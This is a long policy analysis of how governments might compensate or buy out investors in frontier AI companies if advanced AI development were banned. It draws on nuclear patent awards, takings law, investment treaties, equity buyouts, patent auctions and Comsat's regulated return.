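Congress has banned private rights in a dangerous technology before and set up compensation in the same law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. It cancelled existing patents of this kind and let inventors apply for payment. Officials could consider the invention's importance, its cost to the owner and the amount of public money spent on it.

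Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues patented a method of making radioactive substances with slow neutrons before the United States entered the war. In 1953 the government paid $300,000 for the rights. In 1955 Glenn Seaborg and three other scientists received $400,000 for their work on plutonium. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, so neither award was more than about 0.02% of that.

These amounts are a poor guide to what AI investors would get. Fermi's group had spent very little and had no commercial business to lose, while AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and have millions of paying customers. The procedure is a more useful model. Owners could apply to a specialist board instead of spending years in court, and Congress could tell the board how much weight to give past spending.

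### The June 2026 access order

The government has already forced two frontier models offline for a short time, without offering compensation. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it couldn't separate out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models stayed available.

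The department relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation meant to keep exports away from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown describes both uses as new. In published opinions, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

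On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos controls. It later withdrew the whole order, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and by 1 July Fortune (2026) reported that the models were available again.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Legion called the harm immediate and existential, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, but Mayer Brown reports that it asked the court to cancel the order, which is different from asking for damages. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and harm its reputation. Mint's account of the prospectus includes no figure for sales lost in June.

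Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was 45% higher than its second-quarter revenue, according to thezvi, which implies second-quarter sales of about $127 million a day. If the shutdown cost the company a tenth of its sales for 18 days, it lost roughly $230 million.

Anthropic would have trouble recovering this loss as a taking. The order was brief and the company kept its models. The government could also say that it had restricted only foreign users, and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans. In 1993 an appeals court rejected a takings claim by Mitchell Arms, whose permits to import rifles the government had withdrawn, because the company had no property right to import them. The more the government controls AI sales through licences, the more often it will be able to make the same argument.

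### What could foreign shareholders claim?

Foreign shareholders can rely on the Takings Clause too, since it protects foreign owners of property in the United States. Some could also bring a case before an international tribunal under the investment treaties the United States has with about 40 countries, or under trade agreements with similar terms. The trade agreement with Singapore lets Singaporean investors bring such cases, which could help GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic. No US treaty gives Japanese investors this right, so SoftBank, which has a large stake in OpenAI, would need US courts or the Japanese government's help.

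These treaties require fair market value for expropriated property, measured just before the expropriation and excluding any change in value caused by people knowing it was coming. That would avoid the argument about whether a ban came first. Tribunals have often let shareholders claim for the fall in the value of their own shares, although the US government opposes this.

Winning would still be difficult. Under the newer US treaties, tribunals judge regulations by the Penn Central factors, and general rules to protect public safety count as expropriations only in rare cases. Many of these treaties also exempt measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. The United States has never lost a case that a foreign investor brought under one of these agreements.

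Germany's experience suggests that a claim can still be worth bringing. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations. The Swedish company Vattenfall brought a case under a treaty, and German power companies sued in German courts. The constitutional court found that the government owed them some compensation for wasted investment and lost production. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. Countries founding a joint project could agree in advance how to handle such claims by one another's investors.

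### What would a contract have to add?

Suppose a ban cuts a company from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion, the value of the business it may still run. Its owners have lost $1.2 trillion. Suppose also that its lawyers see a 10% chance of recovering the whole loss in court, which is optimistic on the precedents. Leaving aside legal costs and delay, the claim is worth $120 billion:

outside option = permitted business + chance of winning × loss = $300 billion + 10% × $1,200 billion = $420 billion

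The smallest acceptable offer depends on what the company must give up by signing. The table converts each amount into a permanent yearly fee, using a 10% cost of capital, and compares the fee with costs of $60 billion a year.

| What signing would require | Least the contract must add ($ billion) | Yearly fee ($ billion) | Fee as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the company keeps its permitted business and its claim | Just over 0 | Just over 0 | Just over 0% |
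| Dropping the claim | 120 | 12 | 20% |
| Closing the permitted business | 300 | 30 | 50% |
| Both | 420 | 42 | 70% |
| For comparison, full compensation while keeping the permitted business | 1,200 | 120 | 200% |

If the company keeps everything, almost any fee is enough. A 5% fee, worth $30 billion at the same 10% rate, would also persuade it to drop a claim with less than a 2.5% chance of success. A fee at the 15% legal ceiling would be enough for a claim with up to a 7.5% chance of success. The government would need to pay far more if it asked the company to close the permitted business, so it would do better to let the company keep its older models.

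The outside option could also be lower than $420 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments exclude $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments without fixed amounts. If a company still owed money like this after a ban, and the $300 billion didn't account for it, the company might face bankruptcy and accept almost any offer. But investors who expected a future Congress to repeal the ban would want more before giving up the right to return to business.

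### Should the government pay more than it owes?

The law may not require a government to compensate investors for a ban, but the government can choose to. The fairness argument for paying is that everybody would benefit from safer AI development, while a few shareholders would bear the cost. The Supreme Court has given much the same reason for the Takings Clause. Many of the shareholders would be pension funds and employees who had no part in deciding how fast the companies developed AI.

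Payment could also make a ban easier to pass and harder to undo. In 2004 Congress ended a system of tobacco quotas that had raised the value of many farms, and paid the quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years. The payments gave farmers a reason to accept the change, and taxpayers had less reason to object because the money came from a charge on tobacco companies. Compensation would also answer the worry, based on Rogerson's argument about prizes, that a ban would make investors less willing to fund the next important technology.

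A promise of compensation might improve safety too. Suppose a company's engineers find a danger, and reporting it would raise the chance of a ban by five percentage points. Without compensation, the report would cost shareholders $60 billion in expected value (5% of $1.2 trillion). That is twice what they gained from the lower accident risk in the testing example, so they would have a strong reason to want the danger kept quiet. Full compensation would remove that reason, because shareholders would lose nothing from a ban.

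But full compensation would also protect a company from the consequences of building something so dangerous that the government had to ban it. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro showed in a 1984 paper that landowners who expect full payment will build too much on land the government may soon take. AI companies might likewise order more chips and train larger models than if they had to bear the loss themselves. The largest payments would go to the companies with the most valuable frontier businesses, which are often those that moved fastest.

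Investors may also have already received a discount for the risk of a ban. If buyers see a 10% chance that a ban without compensation would cut a company's value from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion, they will pay about $1.38 trillion for it. Compensating them after a ban would cover a risk for which they had already received a $120 billion discount. Sanders makes a different objection, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes and disputes. He argues that the companies trained their models on other people's writing, art and code, mostly without paying for it, so the public already has a claim to part of the value that investors would be asking it to buy.

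Compensating investors for an 80% loss on the combined $2.75 trillion value of Anthropic and OpenAI would cost $2.2 trillion, or about $6,500 for every person in the United States. Some of the richest investors in the world would be compensated partly by people who had never owned a share.

Fairness is a stronger argument for repaying money that investors put into a company than for replacing profits they hoped to make. Congress could therefore promise in advance to refund part of that money. The promise could exclude companies that hid a danger, as well as any spending after a set date, so that nobody could enlarge a claim by building faster.

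## What would it cost to buy out shareholders, and how would it change safety incentives?

A government could compensate investors in full by buying their shares, but this would cost trillions of dollars. In such an equity buyout, the owners would give up their claim on future profits in exchange for money now, and a government that bought all the shares would also control what the company does next. A buyout would fix the main weakness of a contractor's fee, which gives the owners only a small fraction of what they would lose.

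### The price of a full purchase

The buyer of a whole listed company normally has to pay more than the market price, since current shareholders tend to think their shares are worth at least that much. Premiums of 20% to 40% are common. Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was 38% above the share price before he disclosed his stake.

The table assumes a 30% premium and counts all of Anthropic's roughly 18 billion fully diluted shares. The low and high share prices come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

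| Company and price | Market value ($ trillion) | Cost with a 30% premium ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its offering price, $83 | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| Anthropic at its low on 25 November, $73.85 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Anthropic at its high on 3 December, $122.18 | 2.20 | 2.86 |
| OpenAI at its November funding round | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| **Both, with Anthropic at $83** | **2.75** | **3.58** |

Buying both companies for $3.58 trillion would cost about half of the roughly $7 trillion the US federal government spent in its 2025 fiscal year. If the government borrowed the money at 5.29%, its ten-year bond yield in September, it would pay about $189 billion a year in interest. At Anthropic's price on 3 December, the cost of both companies would rise to about $4.5 trillion.

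Taxpayers would get two businesses for this money. If the government kept selling the models, the profits might eventually cover the interest. The government would also take over what the companies owe, including Anthropic's $895.4 billion of spending commitments. If it closed the commercial side for the sake of safety, it would have paid trillions of dollars for profits that nobody would earn. That could still be worth the money if it prevented a catastrophe, but the project would then need a separate budget for its own work.

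The government would recover some of the price through capital gains tax, though pension funds, charities and most foreign investors wouldn't owe it. It also wouldn't need to persuade every shareholder. In a merger under Delaware law, the directors and the holders of a majority of the votes can bind everyone else, and shareholders who object to a cash price can usually ask a court to value their shares.

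### Why the market price is hard to use

Anthropic's share price rose by 65% in the eight days between its low and its high. A government buying at a 30% premium would have paid $1.1 trillion more at the high than at the low. Buyers often deal with this problem by averaging prices over several months, but Anthropic has been listed only since 19 November. The government could instead apply the premium to the offering price of $83, but it would then pay $107.90 a share, and somebody who bought at $122.18 in December would lose about $14 a share.

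Investors also set these prices by trading a small part of each company. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as existing owners can sell more of their shares. OpenAI's valuation comes from a single sale of about 1.2% of the company, which raised half of what OpenAI first sought, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

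Google DeepMind has no share price because it belongs to Alphabet. An appraiser could compare it with Anthropic, but Google builds DeepMind's models into its search engine and cloud services, and it would be hard to tell how much of the profit from those products comes from the models. Alphabet would have a strong incentive to argue that most of it does. The government could avoid this dispute by buying all of Alphabet, but it would then also own YouTube and the world's largest search engine.

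News of a purchase would also move prices. After the White House supported President Trump's suggestion that the government might buy into the chip maker Nvidia, its shares rose by nearly 5%, according to NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'*. A 5% rise would add $75 billion to the value of a $1.5 trillion company. A promise to pay 30% above the current market price would be worse, because traders would bid the shares up towards the offer, and the offer would rise with them. The government would have to set a fixed dollar price, based on trading before anyone expected a purchase. No such price exists for Anthropic, because its shares began trading after Trump started talking about public stakes in AI companies in June.

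A threatened ban, by contrast, would lower the buyout price. If a ban would cut a company's value from $1.5 trillion to $300 billion, and investors think it has a 50% chance of happening, they will value the company at $900 billion. A government that made the threat and then offered a 30% premium would pay $1.17 trillion instead of $1.95 trillion. Shareholders would appear to get a generous price, but they would receive $330 billion less than the company was worth before the threat. If the government seized the company, it is unsettled whether courts would allow a lower price after a ban. In a voluntary sale, shareholders would have only their bargaining power to protect them.

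### Could an auction find the price?

In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way for governments to price things that don't have a reliable market price. He wanted governments to buy patents and let everybody use the inventions, which would lower prices without taking away the inventor's reward. His example was the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, whose patent the French government bought in 1839.

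Under Kremer's method, the government invites sealed bids for a patent. It uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner, then offers the inventor that amount multiplied by a fixed markup. If the inventor accepts, the government usually buys the patent and makes the invention free to use. In a small share of cases, which it picks at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead. Bidders don't know in advance which cases these will be, so they have a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth.

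Suppose a company values a patent at $100 million and has a one in ten chance of getting it if it bids highest. An honest bid might get it the patent for less than that, but a careless bid of $150 million could make it overpay by $50 million.

The method works better for thousands of patents than for three or four AI companies. If the random draw sent Anthropic to a private bidder, the joint project would have to compete with a company it had meant to buy. Few bidders could pay $1.5 trillion anyway. The government could auction 1% of the company instead, but the stock market already prices small stakes every day, and neither price would show what control of the company is worth.

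The companies' values also depend on one another. OpenAI would be worth more if Anthropic left the market, so bidders would need to know whether Anthropic was leaving. For competing patents, Kremer proposed a single random draw to decide whether the government bought all of them or sold all of them. For AI companies, this would mean accepting a chance that the project never happened. Bids would also depend on whether the winner could go on training frontier models. Before the auction, the government would therefore have to decide whether it meant to pay what a company was worth before a ban on that training or after one.

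An auction would be most useful for DeepMind, which has no share price. To bid seriously, however, outsiders would need to inspect secret models and research plans, which a security-minded project would want to prevent. Alphabet might also encourage a friendly company to bid too much, since that company would probably never have to pay. Kremer recognised the danger of such collusion in patent auctions.

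His markup makes less sense for frontier AI. He included it because inventions are often worth much more to society than their owners can collect, and a larger reward encourages people to invent. A frontier AI company may also produce large benefits that its owners can't collect, but it may expose outsiders to a $5 trillion accident, as in the testing example, so paying it double could reward it for creating a danger.

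### Buying a minority stake

Buying a minority stake would cost less than buying out all the shareholders, but it would also change safety incentives less. The government gets part of the future profits, while the other owners keep their shares, their risks and usually their control of the company. The purchase compensates existing owners only if they sell their own shares. If the company issues new shares instead, the money goes to the company, and each existing owner holds a smaller percentage of the company.

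In the main recent example, the US government agreed in August 2025 to put $8.9 billion into the chip maker Intel for 9.9% of its shares. Intel issued new shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was almost $25. According to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026), $5.7 billion came from grants that the government had not yet paid out under a law supporting American chip factories. Intel therefore gave up shares partly for money it had expected to receive as grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions.

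Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the government's stake in Intel was worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut it to roughly $41 billion. The government was still about $32 billion ahead. Intel's other shareholders also gained because investors became more optimistic about the company, but nobody had asked these shareholders to give up a commercial business. A similar deal with Nvidia would be harder to arrange, as The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out, because Nvidia hasn't received similar grants that the government could turn into shares.

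Several politicians and companies have proposed public stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan is the largest. His bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, of half the stock of every company with at least $200 million of yearly AI sales, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold and vote the shares. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. That implies the taxed companies are worth about $14 trillion in total, five times the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of that value would have to come from other companies. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reports that the public would also get equal representation on company boards.

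Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it "virtually no chance" of passing. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

In July, Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a much smaller stake, 5% of its shares. That would be worth $62.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5% of six large AI companies would be worth about $800 billion, and argue that even this is too little for the permanent public fund they want.

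The Trump administration was already interested in taking stakes in AI companies. *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) described talks with OpenAI in June that had not produced final terms. Around the start of October, Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The CoinGape article also reports that a person familiar with Anthropic's position said in July the company had held no such talks.

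| Deal or proposal | Public stake | What existing owners would receive | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, no board seat | Nothing directly; Intel gets up to $8.9 billion | Agreed in August 2025 |
| Sanders's bill | 50%, with votes and board seats | Nothing | Introduced in June 2026, not passed |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% | Nothing | Still only discussed in late November |
| Trump's suggestion for Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | "I might", around 1 October |

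Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to give the government shares as a donation, so the company's other owners would together lose $62.5 billion without compensation. They might think the goodwill was worth it. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes, so OpenAI's investors would at least not be the only ones to lose money.

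### Keeping private shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for leaving the companies that develop AGI in private hands, under close government regulation, and letting people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. Foreign countries would then have less reason to fear or sabotage an American project, since they could share in its profits. A government could choose to buy shares, but the model wouldn't require it to spend trillions of dollars.

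Bostrom's model needs no compensation scheme, because it doesn't take the business away from its owners. It also gives both the company and the host government a chance to stop a dangerous project, whereas a government that owned the project could go ahead on its own.

Critics object that the plan would reward founders and early investors, some of whom they blame for starting a dangerous race. Bostrom replies that these people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating what they earned. He would allow higher taxes on enormous fortunes, as long as the rates stayed well below 100%. Such taxes would address the complaint that a few people would end up with too much, but they wouldn't satisfy critics who think those people deserve nothing.

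The shares would also go to people who could afford them. A family in Malawi with no savings would gain nothing from the right to buy Anthropic shares at $83. A government or charity could buy shares for the family, but if many governments did this, the plan would become expensive, and saving public money was one of its attractions.

New investment could speed up development too. Governments could avoid giving the companies more cash by buying only from existing shareholders, but this would still raise share prices and make later fundraising easier. Bostrom relies on regulation to control the danger, so the safety of his model depends on regulators being independent and well informed. Owners would still lose sales to rivals whenever they waited.

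### Who would want six more months of testing?

After a full cash purchase, former shareholders would have no vote, and they would neither gain from an early release nor lose money on their old shares if there were an accident. The public owner would decide when to release, and its incentives would depend on which gains and losses it counted. In the testing example, the delay affects possible owners as follows.

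| Owner, effects in billions of invented dollars | No rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders | +10 | −20 |
| Former shareholders, already paid in cash | 0 | 0 |
| Public owner that counts everybody's losses | +110 | +80 |
| Public owner that counts only the company's finances | +10 | −20 |
| Government with a 5% stake, counting only that stake | +0.5 | −1 |

A public owner that ran the company to make money would have the same reasons to hurry as the shareholders it replaced. An owner that counted everybody's losses would want the testing whether or not the company had a rival. A government that cares mostly about its own citizens falls between the two. If half the accident's damage to outsiders fell abroad, such a government would count $50 billion of benefit to outsiders from the testing instead of $100 billion. Its net gain from the testing would still be $60 billion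 without a rival and $30 billion with one.

Governments also hurry for political and military reasons. A president may want a success before an election, and generals may fear that another country will develop advanced AI first. CoinGape reports that Trump defended rapid development by saying "Whoever wins AI wins". A government that had just borrowed $3.58 trillion might also feel pressure to show that the purchase was earning money. The interest would be the same whether it released the model now or in six months, but a finance minister would probably still want sales to start soon.

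Buying all the leading companies at once would let a single owner stop them from racing one another, though rivals abroad would remain. Buying only one would spend public money and still leave that company competing with the others.

Private shareholders don't always oppose delays. In late November, Anthropic's chief executive said that the company had postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. The shares opened higher on 30 November and last traded at $98.85, up from $91.88. The rise suggests that the delay didn't worry investors much, but it doesn't show that they welcomed it, because they were also reacting to fast revenue growth and the prospect that index funds would buy the stock.

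### When the regulator owns shares

A minority public stake leaves the other owners under the same commercial pressure. It also gives the government a financial reason to protect the company it regulates. A 5% stake in a $1.5 trillion company is worth $75 billion, and a ban that cut the company's value by 80% would cost the government $60 billion. The public accounts would show that loss at once, but not the harm avoided by preventing an accident.

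In the testing example, the delay reduces the value of the government's 5% stake by only $1 billion, even with a rival. Officials who compared that loss with a $100 billion benefit to outsiders would choose more testing. But they might not make the comparison, because one department would be responsible for the value of the stake and another for safety.

The government already has this problem with other companies. It owns stakes in 41 of them, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, compares the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams" and worries that it will favor the companies it partly owns over their competitors. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a decision against it was based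 only on safety.

If the government held equal stakes in every leading company, as Altman suggested, it would have no financial reason to favour one over another, but it would still profit when the whole industry grew quickly. Putting the stakes in an independent fund with no power over regulation would further reduce this conflict of interest. Norway's public investment fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any listed company to 10%, as TAG24 notes.

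Sanders wants the public stake to influence decisions. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Half the votes and half the board could give them that ability, unlike a 5% stake without a board seat. However, his fund would also pay every American a yearly dividend of more than $1,000. A family of four that had come to rely on $4,000 a year might object to a long pause, even if the commission thought it necessary for public safety.

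A government can buy control without a large share of the profits. In 2025 the U.S. government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some company decisions. A similar share in an AI company could let officials block a release without the government owning stock that would lose value as a result. Shareholders would bear the cost of each veto, which is $20 billion in the simplest version of the testing example, and would probably want payment for accepting that risk.

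### Paying part of the price later

Sellers who are paid in full at the sale have no financial reason to care about later accidents, so the buyer could delay part of the payment. Suppose the government holds back $300 billion and pays it five years later, with interest, unless the company's model causes a major accident. Testing that reduces the chance of an accident by two percentage points would then be worth $6 billion to the sellers (2% of $300 billion).

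The wrong kind of later payment could easily undo this. If the contract also promised the sellers a $50 billion bonus for reaching a certain level of capability by a fixed date, and six months of testing made the company miss that deadline, the sellers would be $44 billion worse off. To balance a bonus of that size, the government would have to hold back $2.5 trillion, which is more than the whole price of the company. Even if the testing only made the bonus less likely, the sellers would oppose it if their chance of earning the bonus fell by more than 12 percentage points.

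The date when the five years start also affects the incentive to test. If they started only when the company released the model, and the government paid no interest, testing would delay the payment by six months. At a 10% discount rate, the sellers would lose about $5 billion by testing, even after allowing for the lower accident risk. The government could avoid this by paying interest or by setting a payment date that didn't depend on the release.

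Some takeovers already include contingent value rights, which promise the sellers more money if a stated event happens. When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it gave shareholders cash, its own shares and a right to another $9 per share if American regulators approved three drugs by set dates. The pandemic delayed a factory inspection, and the regulators approved one of the drugs about five weeks after its deadline, so the rights, which could have paid about $6.4 billion, became worthless.

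The delay also saved Bristol-Myers Squibb the $6.4 billion. The sellers' representative sued, claiming the company had deliberately moved slowly, which the company denied. A government that held back $300 billion would face the same suspicion if it decided that a minor incident counted as a major accident. An independent panel could make that decision instead, using a definition written before the sale.

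Holding back money works best on people who can still affect the outcome. A pension fund that has sold its shares can't make a model safer, so withholding its money would only make it demand a higher price. The government would do better to pay passive investors at once and hold back money from founders and managers who stay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion. If the government held back $10 billion from each of the seven founders, the testing would be worth $200 million to each of them, before counting their pledges to charity.

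Payments of this kind can't help prevent accidents that would kill everybody. People who expect such an accident already have enough reason to avoid it, and those who think it impossible will ignore the threat of losing money.

### What would happen to employees' shares?

A cash buyout would pay employees well for their shares and might encourage them to leave. The Paypers reports that Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. A buyout would turn that wealth into cash. An engineer with $5 million of shares would receive $6.5 million at a 30% premium, and might retire at 35.

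Employees are also due shares that they will receive only if they stay for several more years. The government could replace these with fixed cash payments on the same schedule. Employees would still have a reason to stay, but the payments wouldn't depend on how fast the company released its next model. New employees would need higher salaries because they could no longer hope for a large gain in the share price.

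The government could also make part of each payment depend on avoiding an accident. But if six more months of testing lowered the chance of an accident by two percentage points, the testing would be worth only $20,000 to an engineer with $1 million at risk. A $200,000 bonus for launching on time would be worth ten times as much. The project would therefore do more good by banning launch bonuses than by penalizing accidents.

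Penalties could also encourage people to hide problems. An engineer who feared losing $1 million might keep quiet about a fault and hope it caused no harm. To discourage this, the contract could exempt from the penalty anyone who reported the danger before the accident, even if managers ignored the warning.

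## What would a guaranteed return do to safety incentives?

A government could pay investors a set yearly return on an agreed amount of capital and let them keep their shares instead of buying them out. The return would be guaranteed if investors received it whatever the project earned. Regulators have set the returns of electricity, gas and telephone companies for more than a century. They also set the return of Comsat, a private American company that managed an international satellite project.

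### How regulators set a return

A utility often has no competitors, so a regulator limits what it can charge. The regulator works out how much revenue the company needs to cover its costs and pay its investors:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + rate of return × rate base

Operating costs are yearly expenses such as wages and electricity. Depreciation gradually repays investors the money they spent on equipment. The rate base is the capital on which the company earns a return, usually the cost of its plant minus the depreciation so far.

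Suppose an AI company owns $200 billion of chips and data centres, writes them off evenly over five years, and spends $60 billion a year on everything else. At a 10% rate of return, it could collect $120 billion in the first year: $60 billion for operating costs, $40 billion for depreciation and $20 billion for investors' return. If it bought no new equipment, the rate base would fall to $160 billion in the second year and the return to $16 billion. Over five years investors would receive $260 billion. If their cost of capital is 10%, those payments are worth $200 billion at the start. Investors would recover their investment with a normal return, but would not be compensated for the larger profits they had hoped to make.

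A regulated return is also less certain than a guaranteed one. The regulator sets prices that should produce the return, but the company earns less if customers buy less than expected. Under a guarantee, the government would make up the difference. The government could also fix the base permanently at $200 billion, so that investors would receive $20 billion every year but never get their capital back.

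### The base matters more than the rate

A guaranteed return of 10% would give investors $20 billion a year on $200 billion of paid-in capital, or $150 billion a year on a market value of $1.5 trillion. Raising the rate on paid-in capital to 15% would add only $10 billion a year, and the government would have to pay 75% to reach $150 billion.

A 10% return on paid-in capital would still pay investors $20 billion a year, nearly seven times the $3 billion they would get from an ordinary contractor's fee of 5% on $60 billion of costs.

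The Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument about the base in Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas (1944). The Commission had allowed Hope, a West Virginia gas company, a return of 6.5% on $33.7 million, the depreciated cost of its interstate property, or about $2.2 million a year. Hope wanted at least 8%, which would have raised the return on that base to $2.7 million. It also estimated that rebuilding its property would cost $97 million, and a 6.5% return on that would have been $6.3 million.

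The Court upheld the Commission's order. It ruled that shareholders' returns should match those on other investments of similar risk and be high enough to keep the company financially sound and able to raise new capital. A regulator could choose its own method as long as the overall result was reasonable.

The Court also explained that a regulator can't use a company's market value as the base, because that value depends on the returns investors expect the regulator to allow. If a government promised 10% a year on whatever an AI company was worth, investors would receive $150 billion a year if they valued it at $1.5 trillion and $300 billion if they valued it at $3 trillion, and the payments would justify either valuation.

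A joint project could avoid this circularity by using the company's value on a fixed date. A guarantee would also justify a lower rate, since investors would no longer bear the business risk. If they accepted the 5.29% yield on ten-year government bonds, $79 billion a year for ever would be worth $1.5 trillion. The government would pay the same $79 billion a year in interest if it borrowed $1.5 trillion to buy the shares. A full guarantee on market value is therefore much like a buyout paid in instalments, and costs about as much.

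### What Comsat's investors were promised

Congress created Comsat in 1962 to develop international satellite communications as a business. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's project, to own the satellites. Comsat managed the system and held the American stake. It sold 10 million shares at $20 each, half to telephone and telegraph companies and half to the public.

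Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat's members put in capital, paid to use the satellites, and received a return on their investment. Carl Reber, who worked on Comsat's international finances, described the members' dispute over the size of this return in *Interview with Carl Reber* (Safely, 1984). Comsat asked for 20% before tax, because taxes would take about half. Many of the other members were government bodies that paid no tax, and a Swiss delegate proposed no return at all. The members eventually settled on 14%.

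Comsat cared about the rate because it owned more of the system than it used. It started with 61% of the investment but expected to account for only about 40% of the use. For every $100 of return that users paid, Comsat would contribute about $40 and receive $61. A member with equal shares of ownership and use would get back what it paid, whatever the rate. An AI project would face the same disagreement if some countries supplied most of the capital and others did most of the buying.

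Comsat's profit depended only partly on Intelsat's target. Comsat resold satellite capacity to American communications carriers, such as telephone companies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated Comsat's prices. Comsat filed its first prices in May 1965, but the FCC didn't rule on Comsat's return until December 1975.

### The fight over Comsat's return

The FCC started with the 7.3% yield on government bonds and added four percentage points for risk, which gave shareholders a return of 11.3%. Comsat wanted at least 15%. Comsat had no debt, but the FCC calculated its return as if it had borrowed 45% of its capital at 10.2%, as a typical utility might. The combined rate was 10.8%, and Comsat could earn up to 11.8% if it found ways to save money.

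More money was at stake in the dispute over the base. Comsat wanted a return on all the capital its investors had committed, including compensation for early years when it had earned less than it thought fair. The FCC allowed a return on the depreciated cost of Comsat's plant, plus some start-up and research costs. It rejected other items that made up about half of Comsat's proposed base. Halving the base halves the return, while cutting the shareholders' rate from 15% to 11.3% reduces it by only a quarter.

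Comsat appealed, and in October 1977 a federal appeals court upheld both the 11.3% and the FCC's general approach to the base, relying heavily on Hope (*Communications Satellite Corp. v. F. C. C*; MacKinnon, 1977). But the court found that the FCC had acted unfairly by imputing 45% debt all at once without warning. Comsat and the FCC later agreed to phase in the imputed debt over five years, according to Reber.

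Comsat calculated that its first shareholders had earned only 6.45% a year between 1964 and 1973, and wanted later customers to make up the shortfall. The court refused because companies normally earn less at first, and early investors had also been hoping for a rise in the share price. MacKinnon mentions that people were urged in 1964 to buy the shares, put them away and let their grandchildren benefit. But Comsat conceded that the 1962 law did not entitle it to any particular profit, or to a profit at all.

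In August 1978 Comsat cut its prices by about 48%, partly because of its settlement with the FCC, according to COMSAT (1979). That year it also bought back two million shares for about $75 million, or $37.50 each. American consumer prices had slightly more than doubled since 1964, so a shareholder who paid $20 a share in 1964 and sold in the buyback would have lost a little purchasing power, not counting dividends.

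Regulators later limited Comsat's profits in good years. It had to refund $38.8 million, including interest, for earning more than its authorized 12.48% return between August 1984 and the end of 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The FCC voted to reduce the refund* (1987). Customers therefore got back some of the later excess, although they hadn't had to make up the early shortfall. But the FCC had let Comsat keep everything it collected before the 1975 decision and recover many of its start-up costs.

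### What should AI investors ask for in writing?

Anthropic rents most of its computing, so a rule like the FCC's would give its investors much less than 10% on the money they paid in. Suppose they had paid in $200 billion, and the company had spent $160 billion on salaries, rent and other running costs and $40 billion on equipment still in use. A 10% return on the equipment would be $4 billion a year, compared with $20 billion on the full amount. A contract that promised a "fair return" without defining what the return is calculated on could lead to either result.

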